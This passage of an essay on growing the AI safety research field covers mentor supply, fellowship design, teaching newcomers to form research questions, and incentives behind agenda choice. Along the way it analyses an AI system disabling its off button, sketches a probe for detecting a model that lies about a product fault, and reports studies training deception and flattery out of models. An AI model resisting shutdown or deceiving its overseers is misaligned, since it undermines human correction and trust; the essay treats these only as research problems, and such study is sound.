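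In 2023, fellowships were limited more by money than by a shortage of trusted mentors, but mentors may be the tighter limit now. Hiring is limited mostly by senior staff's time and sometimes by permission to hire. If a donor doubled the number of fellowship places without affecting hiring, the main effect would be that more people finished a fellowship and then competed for the same jobs.

### How fast the pool of mentors could grow

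If fellowships train future mentors, the number of mentors next year depends on how many stay and how many former fellows are ready to join them:

Mentors next year = mentors this year × (1 − departure rate) + fellows who started D years before next year × share of fellows who become mentors

Fellows take years to become mentors, so the number of mentors lags behind the number of fellowship places. Suppose there are 100 mentors, 10% of them stop each year, and 10% of fellows become mentors four years after starting their fellowship. Suppose also that programmes have offered 120 places a year until now and will offer 300 from next year. For the first four years, new mentors come from the smaller cohorts. Twelve arrive each year and about ten leave, so the pool barely grows. From the fifth year, 30 arrive each year.

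| Assumptions | Mentors after four years | Mentors after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 107 | 173 |
| Places stay at 120 a year | 107 | 111 |
| Only 5% of fellows become mentors | 86 | 108 |
| 20% of mentors stop each year | 76 | 120 |
| The delay is two years | 141 | 196 |

Adding places eventually makes a large difference to the number of mentors, but it makes none in the first four years. If only one fellow in 20 becomes a mentor, multiplying the places by two and a half brings the pool of mentors just above its starting size after eight years. This delay matters to anyone who expects powerful AI soon. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd took 2033 as a reasonable central estimate for artificial general intelligence. If fellows take four years to become mentors, places added in 2027 would produce their first mentors in 2031, two years before that date.

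All these numbers are assumptions, and MATS doesn't seem to have published the most important one, the share of fellows who go on to mentor. According to a MATS announcement, about 10% of alumni have co-founded a safety organisation or research team. That is only a rough guide to how many mentor, because not all founders supervise people and many mentors have never founded anything. If a fifth of alumni work outside the field, as the same announcement suggests, then 10% of all alumni is 12.5% of those who stay in it.

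The delay can be shorter than four years. Jesse Hoogland, a MATS alumnus who runs the research organisation Timaeus, was already a mentor in winter 2023–24, about two years after the first MATS cohort began. People who become mentors this quickly are easier to notice than those who take a decade or never supervise anyone, so his case is weak evidence about the average delay.

Departures are hard to measure because mentors can skip a cohort and return later. Only six of the 15 mentors from summer 2023 were on MATS's list for the following winter. Some of the others had probably taken a season off, and Ethan Perez continued to supervise fellows in the extension that autumn. If people mentor in only some cohorts, the pool is larger than any one cohort, but each person supplies fewer places a year.

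The model also leaves out experienced people who come from universities and companies, who must account for much of the growth at MATS. MATS had 446 alumni around the end of 2025, so if 10% had become mentors, there would be 45 of them. It gained 85 mentors between the summers of 2023 and 2026, so on this assumption at least 40 either came from elsewhere or were added by a broader definition of who counts as a mentor. Recruiting established researchers avoids the delay, though it may take some of them away from supervising other people.

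### Research managers and people managers

Mentors and fellows in winter 2023–24 thought MATS's research managers helped them get more done, but the managers freed little of the mentors' time. The median mentor reported gaining four productive hours over ten weeks from research management, and the average was 8.9. The median fellow had about two hours of contact with a mentor each week, or 20 hours in total, so even the average gain was less than half the time needed to mentor another fellow.

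Research managers also gave fellows help they might not otherwise have received, since 57% of mentors said they probably wouldn't have spent the time to give the same support themselves. So research management seems better at improving a fellow's experience than at increasing the number of places. These are participants' own estimates. Of the mentors with a research manager, 40% thought more research experience would make the manager better at the job.

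Inside an organisation, a good manager may make more difference. A co-author of the 2024 study estimated, in a discussion below it, that one manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more Iterators. Kidd considers Amplifiers the easiest opportunity for people trying to expand the field. Ordinary companies train many managers, so organisations don't have to wait for fellows to grow into the job.

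But a manager from outside can't do everything a mentor does. An employee of Anthropic replied to yams and colleagues that its interpretability team considered managers its most important hire but had struggled to find them. The team wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and was enthusiastic about its agenda. Google DeepMind made such jobs easier to fill by separating people managers from research leads. A people manager can run the meetings and help with careers, while the research lead decides whether an experiment makes sense. This saves the research lead some time, but juniors still need the lead to judge their experiments.

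### Learning from groups and peers

Group teaching lets one expert train more people. For winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda took 30 people into a training phase, and others joined who could not progress to the main programme. Participants watched him do research, attended lectures, read papers together and programmed in pairs. They spent the last two weeks on research projects in pairs, and ten then continued to the main programme. He has now worked with about 60 MATS fellows, far more than most mentors could manage.

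Fellows also learn a lot from each other. In the same cohort, 38% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the rest named their peers. But these fellows had already passed a demanding selection and had mentors, so a group of beginners without a mentor might do much worse. Peers can find a bug or criticise a draft, but a reference from another beginner won't reassure an employer.

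Postdocs and doctoral students could fill some of this gap. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes one biosecurity stream in which a fellow meets the mentor for 30 to 60 minutes a week and gets roughly weekly feedback from a junior member of the mentor's group. Technical AI safety could adopt the same arrangement. It gives junior researchers practice at supervising while a senior researcher can still correct them. MATS hasn't compared fellows in this arrangement with fellows who see only a senior mentor.

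### Training and paying mentors

Some people who could mentor may lack confidence or experience. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors estimated that taking part had made them 18% better at mentoring on average. That estimate reflects practice rather than a training course, and nobody checked whether the mentors' later fellows did better. Still, a programme that gives new mentors one fellow each could identify good supervisors before assigning them more.

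Paying mentors more would help only if they made time by giving up something other than their own research or the supervision of colleagues. The same mentors also estimated how large a grant would be worth as much to them as research management. Among those who thought research management had made them more productive, the average answer implied that they valued their time at about $690 an hour. At that rate, two hours a week for ten weeks would cost $13,800 per fellow. The hourly figure is very rough because it comes from dividing one guess by another. Money might persuade a part-time consultant to mentor, but it is unlikely to get a salaried researcher at an AI company to find two more hours a week.

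Making mentoring more useful to the mentor's research could work better. Far fewer mentors reported that MATS had advanced their research agenda than had hoped it would. MATS attributes this mainly to first-time mentors expecting more than fellows can do in ten weeks.

### Longer placements

A fellow who stays longer has time to become useful to the mentor and needs less help each week. Of the 50 fellows who applied for an extension after the winter 2023–24 programme, 36 got one, and MATS reports that mentors usually met them less often than before. Longer stays also help employers, who told Teichman that three months is often too short to tell fellows who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision.

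Some employers instead wanted a four-week trial purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. This might help good candidates who lack a famous referee, but four weeks is too short to teach anyone much. Teichman's interviewees also suggested that every fellow should leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. This would take little effort and could make references easier to compare. It wouldn't help people who never found a mentor, and employers might still give more weight to an evaluation from someone they know.

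Longer placements use more supervision per person. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week on a fellow for 12 weeks and then one hour a week for a six-month extension. The main programme takes 24 hours of the mentor's time and the extension takes about 26 more, enough to supervise a second fellow for 12 weeks. In the model above, 200 places a year with 15% of fellows becoming mentors would eventually produce as many mentors as 300 places with 10%. It is unknown whether an extension raises the share that much, but MATS could find out by checking which of its earlier fellows now supervise someone.

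## How newcomers learn to form research questions

Mentors usually supply the research question in a fellowship, so newcomers have to learn to form their own in some other way. Issa Rice, who keeps a public wiki of notes on AI safety, complained in *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts* that the field had no explicit method for teaching this. He described the implicit plan as reading books and posts, joining discussions and hoping to "think real good by osmosis". He found only three pieces of writing on the subject, all by Abram Demski.

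One remedy Rice suggested was a list of easy open problems, like those that software projects set aside for new contributors or that PhD supervisors give to first-year students. He also suggested mentorship, though he admitted he had no idea how to arrange it.

The note is undated, but Rice wrote it in about 2019 or later, because one of the three pieces is a guide that Demski posted for MIRI around then, judging by its age on the AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page. He probably wrote it before 2022, when several people published exercises that he would have wanted to mention.

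His complaint is now partly out of date. Newcomers have long lists of problems to choose from, and far more of them have mentors. But most of that mentoring helps them answer a question someone else has chosen, and only a few people have tried to teach them how to choose their own.

### Lists of open problems

80,000 Hours links to a list of more than 100 projects and open problems in evaluations and another of more than 45 projects in interpretability. *Alignment research exercises* is closer to what Rice had in mind. Its few dozen exercises range from standard machine-learning knowledge to open research questions and are rated from one to three stars for difficulty. Its author had not tried to solve them all and warned that the ratings could be badly wrong. A PhD supervisor who sets a first problem knows the student and can usually guess how long the problem will take. Someone working from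 a list may not be able to tell whether they are stuck because they lack a skill or because nobody knows how to solve the problem.

Lists also favour problems that someone has already stated clearly. When Arb Research mapped the field's research agendas in 2025, it tried to include early-stage ideas but found that it mostly captured work that people could already write a paper about. A newcomer who picks from such a list practises solving problems, and perhaps choosing between them, but doesn't practise noticing problems that everyone else has missed.

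Some official lists leave more to the reader. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute, sets the aim of understanding how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. That is a whole area of research, and a newcomer would have to narrow it a lot to get a research question.

### Starting from confusion

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, the guide that Demski posted, takes nearly the opposite approach to a list. MIRI wrote it for small local groups that met to work on alignment. It tells readers to stop asking what the field's open questions are and to ask instead, "What are my questions in this field?" People who plan to study first and contribute later may never start, MIRI argues, because there is always more to read. The procedure has four steps:

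1. Write a list of questions, concentrating on what is confusing or what you don't know how to do. If you have no questions, assume that you can solve the whole problem and explain the solution until you get stuck.
2. Choose the question that seems most interesting.
3. Write down everything you know and don't know about it, without worrying at first whether it is true or even meaningful. Then rewrite the claims until each is definitely either true or false.
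4. Keep breaking the question into smaller ones, looking for the simplest case that still confuses you. Write up any concrete result.

Suppose someone is confused about why an AI system might stop people from switching it off. In the third step, they write that the system gains something by finishing its task and loses it if a person presses the off button. In the fourth, they reduce this to a system that receives V for finishing and r for being switched off, and can disable the button at a cost of c. If a person will press the button with probability p, the system can expect to receive:

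- (1 − p)V + pr if it leaves the button alone
- V − c if it disables the button
- r if it presses the button itself.

For any p below 1, the system does best to leave the button alone when r lies between V − c and V. Anyone can check that claim. It also implies that if the penalty for disabling the button is close to zero, the designer has to know the value of the task almost exactly, which leads to a better question: what happens if the designer is wrong about that value?

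MIRI recommends that, in a group, one person explain an idea while another tries to understand it by restating it in different words and looking for at least two interpretations. The listener holds back criticism until the idea is clear enough to evaluate, because MIRI thinks early criticism leads people to abandon vague ideas that contain something useful.

MIRI bases all this on its own experience. It says much of its progress came from a similar procedure, but doesn't report what the local groups produced.

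### Wentworth's exercises

In summer 2022, the independent researcher John Wentworth tested his ideas about training on participants in MATS. In *MATS Models*, he describes putting them into teams of three. One person focused on theory, another focused on experiments, and the third helped the others put their ideas into words and wrote up the results.

Each exercise covers a small part of forming a research question. In one, participants write down everything they can think of about a topic, to use as raw material later. In another, one person tries to turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture while a partner keeps asking for concrete examples but adds no ideas of their own. Wentworth found that almost no one asked for examples persistently enough. Participants also design quick experiments meant to give more than a yes-or-no answer.

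The "game tree of alignment" is the exercise most directly concerned with choosing a problem. Participants list strategies for making AI safe, how each would fail, how to patch the failure and how the patch would fail. They then look for failures that recur across strategies, since those are probably the problems worth working on. About 15 participants built one tree in a shared document, and many complained that it was unmanageable. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* presents a similar exercise, which was devised independently of Demski's earlier description.

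Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends, and he hopes the game tree will bring them to the important problems sooner. His main example is that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano all arrived by different paths at ontology identification, which roughly means finding the parts of a machine's model of the world that correspond to human concepts. Their agreement is some evidence that the problem is central. But they belong to a small community whose members read each other's work, and other experienced people disagree. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023), for example, lists Wentworth's research among the directions Ngo thinks newcomers overrate.

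A teacher who measures success by whether students agree with his conclusions can't easily tell whether he has taught them to find good questions or passed on his assumptions. MIRI hoped instead for a field where people explore different questions from different starting points.

*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* is a participant's day-by-day record of the next round, in autumn 2022. The group met online four times a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. On the first day, participants had to find something about alignment to disagree on with each of several partners, and the writer realised they had few views of their own. The writer got the most from defining a vague concept mathematically and from choosing a mathematical topic just beyond their grasp to study and explain. But the writer and some others made little progress on experiments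 with a simple image classifier, and the writer came up with little of interest when asked to invent measuring instruments for alignment.

Wentworth replied that many exercises had needed more time and that he had run the conjecture workshop badly. Many participants defined a concept precisely but never claimed anything about it. In the off-button example, they would have defined V, r and c without making a claim that anyone could prove or refute.

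Participants reported getting a lot from doing each workshop once, but he didn't know how often people should repeat them or whether the skills last. The summer training took three weeks, and he thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. They would spend part of that year trying to solve problems that no one else had solved.

### Refine, which aimed at new agendas

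Conjecture, an AI safety company, set up an incubator called Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) explains that Conjecture did this because it thought the available mentoring centred on a few existing research directions. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the incubator, and the first group ran from August to October 2022. Conjecture planned to teach participants little and give them a lot of feedback on their ideas.

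Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, scored it zero out of five against that aim in *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. Of the others, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training.

In the exit survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. They may well have been right, since several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. But the programme achieved its purpose with none of the five. Participants' praise is therefore weak evidence that any of these methods teaches people to originate research.

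Five people are also too few to show that the approach can't work. If one participant in ten normally developed a new agenda, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time. If one in three did, that would happen 13% of the time. The result is a reason not to expect frequent success from a three-month programme, but it is weak evidence about whether the programme has a small chance of producing something valuable.

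Shimi thought he had made mistakes at every stage. He advertised mainly through effective altruism and rationalist websites, so he attracted similar people and had no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate ideas, admit mistakes, tolerate the difficulties of independent work and start on alignment immediately. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these. He also wished he had begun with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in people's views of alignment, so that participants had a good understanding of the problem before they asked for feedback on their own solutions.

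Shimi's view conflicts with MIRI's advice to follow one's curiosity and study only when a question demands it. Refine is slight evidence for his view, since he tried giving feedback first and was disappointed. The two approaches may also suit different people. Someone who is already confused about something specific can start there, while someone with only a general interest probably needs to see how earlier proposals failed.

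Shimi eventually came to doubt Refine's goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest part, working out what would solve alignment, to somebody else. He closed Refine to work on that question directly and expected other programmes to cover most of what it had offered.

### Programmes that leave room for a participant's own ideas

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits people from other disciplines, hoping they will bring new ideas. In 2022 its participants had graduate-level research experience in fields such as evolutionary biology, brain science, law and the philosophy of science. People with no research experience would not have qualified. Participants spent three months on research projects under experienced alignment researchers. They had more supervision than participants in Refine, and they probably had knowledge from their own fields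 that their supervisors lacked. Shimi thought PIBBSS had assembled a more varied group than his but had still struggled with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

AFFINE runs residential seminars on the fundamental difficulties of alignment to help participants find new ways of looking at the problem. At its first seminar, participants mostly taught each other, but could ask to talk to a mentor one-on-one. A participant may get several opinions on an idea in a week, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the resulting project works.

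Most other opportunities to pursue original questions offer less help, as for project leads at AI Safety Camp, or come later, as in the MATS extension. A participant in the 2021–22 MATS pilot commented on Shimi's retrospective that the pilot had been more open-ended than later rounds, which were more like apprenticeships. As MATS grew, it apparently moved away from what Rice was asking for.

### Training research taste

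In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) applies the term "research taste" beyond choosing questions to any open-ended decision in research, such as which odd result to investigate or which experiment would distinguish two explanations. He thinks taste depends partly on talent but is mostly learned through experience and feedback.

A researcher may know within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months to find out whether the project was a good idea. In a 12-week fellowship with 60 working days, someone who runs an experiment a day gets about 60 chances to learn from the results, but may get only one chance to learn whether they chose a good project.

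Nanda advises people who are new to interpretability to put off learning to choose research questions. They should first spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, which can simply extend a published paper. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop the project at the end of each sprint unless it is going very well. They should start practising having ideas only at this stage, for example by writing down at least 20 and rating each out of ten.

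Newcomers learn more from feedback when they predict it first. Nanda writes in *How I Think About My Research Process* that researchers learn by trying things, predicting what will happen and checking whether they were right. A newcomer can also predict a mentor's answer before asking a question. If the mentor answers differently, the newcomer can ask why and restate the reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees with the summary. Newcomers can also practice with papers by stopping after the introduction and guessing the methods and results. But published papers give a misleading picture of what usually works, because failed projects are rarely published.

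A newcomer who rates 20 ideas and compares the ratings with a mentor's gets 20 pieces of feedback in an afternoon. But the feedback measures agreement with the mentor, who may be wrong. Suppose a mentor's ratings correlate at 0.5 with how projects turn out, and the newcomer's ratings come to correlate at 0.8 with the mentor's. If the remaining differences between them are noise, the newcomer's ratings will correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the results. Even a perfect imitator would reach only 0.5. Imitation is a quick way for a newcomer to acquire a mentor's judgement, but improving on it requires results from real projects.

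Nanda finds that people usually become confident in their research ideas well before they are good at judging them, and that seeing an exciting idea fail tends to help. He recommends writing down why an idea should work before testing it, so that if it fails, there is specific reasoning to correct.

Theoretical questions are harder to learn from. Someone working on the off-button example can check the algebra in minutes, but the algebra can't show whether a system that maximises a fixed reward is a good model of anything people will build. That may take years to become clear. Rogers-Smith points out in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* that theorists need especially good judgement because they so rarely get feedback from reality. *Deliberate practice for research* discusses publishing a post every week as a way round this, but questions whether even weekly feedback would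 be quick enough. Solving textbook problems would give faster feedback, but might not be worth the time.

Ngo still thinks theory can be worth the risk. His example is game theory, where asking for the best strategy in a precisely defined two-player game was a large part of inventing the subject. But he advises junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until they turn it into code or a proof. This gives them some way to find out that they are wrong, though it may steer them away from questions nobody yet knows how to formalise.

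### From a risk to a two-week question

Newcomers can narrow a large worry to a small question by looking for an assumption that a proposed solution depends on. In one exercise from *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, participants read about an alignment idea, summarise it in at most 100 words, and then use another 100 to explain what would have to be true of the world for the idea to work.

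The engineer in the earlier example wanted to spend four months on probes that detect misbehaviour. The risk is that an AI system deceives the people supervising it and they don't notice. The proposed remedy is a probe that raises an alarm when the model's internal activity looks deceptive. Researchers need examples of lies to train one, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie. A probe trained this way depends on the model's internal activity being similar when it lies under instruction and when it lies for some other reason.

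A newcomer interested in detecting when models lie can ask a question about current models, such as whether a probe trained on lies a model was instructed to tell also detects lies it tells without instruction. This follows the approach of Nanda's interpretability team. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes choosing tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for a larger safety problem.

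In the first week, she tells an open model to answer factual questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely, and trains the probe on its internal activity. She includes prompts that mention lying but ask for a true answer, so that the probe doesn't just learn to recognise the instruction. She also checks that the probe catches nearly all the instructed lies she kept out of training. If it doesn't, her code probably has a mistake, and there is no point in going on.

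She then has the model play a salesperson who has a sales target and knows about a fault in the product, without telling it to lie. She collects conversations until she has 100 in which it denies the fault and 200 in which it is honest. In the second week, she sets the probe's threshold so that it raises an alarm on ten of the honest conversations, or 5%. A useless probe would catch about five of the 100 lies. For comparison, she asks another language model to spot the lies from the salesperson's words alone, at the same false alarm rate.

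Before running the test, she writes down her prediction and what she will do after each result:

| Lies the probe catches, out of 100 | What she does next |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | Gives up the assumption for this model and switches to evaluations |
| 15 to 49 | Tries one more setting before deciding |
| 50 or more, and at least 15 more than the other model | Continues, with a harder test |
| 50 or more, but no clear advantage over the other model | Asks whether anyone needs the probe |

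If she predicts that the probe will catch 60 and it catches eight, she should reconsider training probes on instructed lies, and perhaps the next three months of her plan. If it catches 60, with a margin of error of about ten either way, the assumption has passed one test, but she still wouldn't know whether the probe works on a more capable model that has learned to hide its intentions.

The question is not very original. Other researchers have already built probes for deception, and she should check their results before starting. But she can now explain what her project depends on and what would make her abandon it, which she couldn't do when she wrote her grant proposal. The project would take her two weeks full-time, or about eight weeks at ten hours a week.

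### Whether any of this training works

Shimi is the only one of these teachers who checked his participants' results against a stated aim, and he found none that met it. Wentworth relied on what participants told him, and MIRI on its own researchers' experience. Nanda has supervised many more people than the others, and reports that newcomers he mentors at MATS can often publish a paper at a top conference within months. But he selects them carefully and helps them choose their projects, so their papers are better evidence that he can teach people to carry out research than that he can teach them to form research questions. Nobody seems to have counted how many problems on the public lists newcomers have solved. None of the four compared trained people with similar untrained people.

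MATS could run that comparison cheaply. It could ask every fellow in a cohort to write five research questions at the start, then randomly assign half the fellows to spend a few hours a week on exercises such as the game tree. Everyone would write five more questions at the end. Experienced researchers from several agendas would rate the questions without knowing who wrote them or when. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate improvement of half a standard deviation, MATS would need about 63 fellows in each group, which is roughly one cohort in total. The ratings would still reflect the reviewers' taste, so MATS would also need to check later which questions had led to useful research.

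### Whether AI systems will form the questions

The employers predict that Connectors, who originate research directions, will become more valuable. This forecast depends on the assumption that AI systems will take longer to learn to choose research questions than to answer them. Two studies from summer 2026 are relevant to this assumption, although neither tests it directly.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two strong unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' own authors, who graded the results, rejected both. Repeating the test on one of the papers with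 another company's model produced a similar result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also answered the questions themselves, which could have made them harsh towards a different approach, though it also made them unusually good at spotting a weak one. The agents didn't have to come up with the main question, but they fell short on the later decisions, which are much of what Nanda means by taste.

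AI agents did far better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026). Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten common faults out of a language model, one at a time. The faults included deception, flattery of the user and obeying prompts designed to get round safety rules. The agents found methods that significantly reduced the faults and largely preserved the model's general abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to automated audits over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

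Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because many of them already had public benchmarks, so an agent could try a method, see the score and try again. The study also compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 people, but even a clear win for the agents would only show that they were better at fixing faults that someone had already identified and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues contrast this work with problems such as scalable oversight, where success is much harder to check.

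Agents therefore seem to do best where feedback is quick and clear, which is also where Nanda and Ngo advise beginners to start. Beginners who practise only those parts of research may find themselves competing with agents. The engineer could probably have an agent write the sales conversations and run the probe, but she would still have to find the assumption, choose a fair test of it and decide what result would change her mind.

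AI agents could also help newcomers learn to choose research projects. If an agent cut a three-month project to two weeks, a newcomer could see how six choices turned out in a 12-week fellowship instead of one. The results would be useful only if the newcomer could tell when the agent had made a mistake. Employers told MATS that juniors often fail to spot mistakes in AI-written code.

Neither study tested whether agents could propose an important question from scratch. A newcomer with a mentor could test this on a small scale by writing ten research questions, having a language model write ten more on the same risk, and asking the mentor to rate all 20 without knowing which ones the model wrote.

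## Where the pressure to choose an agenda early comes from

Issa Rice, who complained that the field didn't teach newcomers to have novel thoughts, also felt rushed into choosing an agenda. Issawiki's *There is pressure to rush into a technical agenda* starts from his guess that only one technical agenda will turn out to be useful. For example, if either MIRI or Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is right about the problem, the other's work is probably useless. The agendas that prove useless may still have been reasonable bets when people started them.

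This should make a newcomer choose slowly, but everyone Rice could see had already chosen an agenda. People in the field disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive and about the assumptions under each agenda, but nobody kept an up-to-date record of how uncertain they were. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, occasionally argued about strategy in public, then gave up and returned to technical work. Technical work also had more prestige, and Rice sensed that people saw it as the real work. People on LessWrong had once spent a lot of time on strategic questions, such as whether to copy human brains into computers or make people more intelligent. Rice could find no organisation visibly working on those questions, although AI Impacts studied timelines.

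All this made Rice feel pressure to make up his mind about strategy quickly and move on to technical research. He says the pressure wasn't decisive and stresses that he is describing his own emotional experience. He suggests that other people may feel pressure to talk about timelines all the time. His note is undated, but it apparently describes a time when the field was smaller and MIRI still did technical research.

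Rice thinks it is reasonable to spend about two years on strategic questions before choosing a technical agenda. He quotes a researcher who could not judge the value of different kinds of safety work until some basic conceptual questions were answered.

Whether two years is too long to study before choosing an agenda depends on how much the study helps and how much time is left. Suppose a newcomer who chooses today has a 20% chance of picking the useful agenda, and two years of study would raise that to 30%. With ten years left, starting now gives an expected 2.0 years of useful work, and studying first gives 2.4. With five years left, the figures are 1.0 and 0.9. The two plans are equal at six years. Ryan Kidd's central estimate for artificial general intelligence is 2033, about seven years away, so on these invented numbers the choice is close. Someone who starts now can also think about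 strategy while working and switch agendas, which favours starting. But study might help more than assumed here, since ten percentage points is a modest gain for two years' work.

### From the application form to the next grant

A newcomer who wants to follow Rice's advice faces practical obstacles. MATS applicants have to choose streams on the application form, and the program's scoring formula favours those who choose streams close to their past work. The choice also depends on which mentors are available. One commenter recalled six mentors working on the theory of agents in an early MATS cohort. In 2025, the same person found five mentors listed under "Agency" and thought only two of them worked on that kind of theory, although MATS had many more mentors by then. An undecided applicant would therefore have had more chances to end up in another field.

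Fellows usually get their project from a mentor and have only a few months to finish it, which favors questions that will probably produce a result with existing methods. In a discussion of these incentives, one researcher thought almost all junior researchers had an incentive to keep grinding out papers for longer than they should. One good paper is worth a lot because it shows strangers that its author can do the work. After that, the researcher thought, people would often do better to spend time learning. The researcher had stopped chasing papers about six months earlier, was much happier, and would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress. Another participant blamed this way of working for a burnout.

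A MATS fellow who wants to continue soon has to apply for an extension, then find a job or a grant before the extension ends. One critic of MATS thought a physicist with $30,000 a year and no programme might do more useful thinking than one who spent a fellowship preparing these applications. A defender of MATS disagreed about the value of mentoring but accepted the complaint about grants. He or she wanted some fellows to have one or two years of funding without a deadline every six months.

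References add to the pressure because they usually come from people who work on the same agenda as the applicant. A fellow who has spent nine months on interpretability has a mentor who can recommend them to other interpretability teams. If the fellow then moves to agent foundations, the mentor can still vouch for their diligence but probably can't judge whether they are good at that kind of mathematics, so the fellow would have to earn part of their reputation again.

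Funders also add to the pressure to choose early. Those MATS interviewed in 2024 wanted more proposals within a few existing directions. One person who had left alignment research said funders had claimed to be desperate for talent, then two years later wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas, which this person described as a bait and switch. They wanted funders to bet on individuals and accept "slow work", in which many failures may come before a result.

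Finally, a newcomer may believe there isn't time to deliberate over an agenda. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the time it takes to write a paper deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, imagines someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years reasoning, "We can't be standing around writing." Spending two years reading about strategy would seem even worse to that person. But expecting it soon doesn't determine which agenda to choose, and a mistake is harder to correct when less time remains.

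Most of these pressures have an ordinary purpose. Mentors want help with their own research, funders want to see results from their grants, and employers want recommendations they can trust. But a newcomer who responds sensibly to each pressure could spend two years working on one agenda without deciding that it was the best one.

### Why the people on easier problems stay

John Wentworth, whose exercises encouraged newcomers to look for the field's central problems, thinks these incentives have shaped the whole field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares most safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. He uses "streetlighting" to mean working on a problem because it is easy, whether or not solving it would help.

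Wentworth explains it with two imaginary newcomers, both recent computer science graduates on a fellowship or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even if someone has tampered with the cameras and other sensors that people rely on. After a few months, she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. In the same few months, he gets some small results, feels he is making progress, and continues. His funders keep supporting him because they can easily see his results but can't easily measure whether the work will help humanity survive.

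This can change a field quickly even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. Each year, 60% of those on the hard problem give up, as do 20% of those on the easier one. After three years, about three people are left on the hard problem and 26 on the easier one. A newcomer arriving then will find almost nine in ten of the remaining researchers working on the easier problem.

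The number of people working on an agenda is therefore weak evidence of its importance. Rice observed that everyone visible had already chosen, but the people who tried something else and left are no longer visible. Several people who discussed Wentworth's argument wanted researchers to publish accounts of failed projects. A newcomer could then learn why Alice left, which might be more useful than reading another of Bob's papers.

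Wentworth thinks companies select among theories in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to be the first to build powerful AI will prefer a safety researcher whose views are compatible with that goal, and the company will then hire people to work on that researcher's agenda. Even a reviewer who disliked most of the essay agreed that companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

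He adds a psychological explanation, using the example of a third newcomer, Carol. She notices that tampering with the sensors would remove the feedback she needs to correct mistakes, and briefly wonders whether she could manage without reliable sensors. She sees no way to begin, so she returns to easier work and justifies it afterwards. She might decide that her results will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem.

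This explanation is much more speculative. One commenter doubted that people turn away like this, because the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. They thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for solving the main problem. Another commenter had met 100 to 200 people who worked mainly on AI safety and thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. Neither had a systematic sample, and their estimates probably depend on what each considers useful.

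The selection argument holds without Carol, but it isn't enough to show that Bob chose badly. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers to other essays for the arguments.

One critic answered with a comparison from AI research. For years, many language researchers thought neural networks learned only superficial patterns and made no progress on real understanding. Making the networks larger seemed unoriginal, and some of the papers that now look most important got little attention when they came out. Work on an easy problem might similarly turn out to be a first step towards the hard one. The critic thought interpretability could be such a step or a dead end.

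Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability. He thought most of the work was poor, but that the field rewarded the right things and might be on track to handle the core problems given about ten times as long as it seemed to have. On this agenda, they disagreed mainly about time. Short timelines usually encourage newcomers to choose something that works quickly, but Wentworth used them to argue that small steps wouldn't handle the core problems soon enough.

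Another reply was that nobody knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists list different ones, and Christiano once wrote down 27 points about his disagreements with Yudkowsky. If most of these theorists are wrong about something important, someone who refuses to abandon a hard problem may spend years on the wrong one. The person who replied guessed that researchers had lost about as much by persisting with doomed agendas as by choosing easy ones. Alice's decision to leave looks better on this view. But others thought she might have left too soon, because theoretical objections don't rule out combining several imperfect methods to get a model to reveal what it knows.

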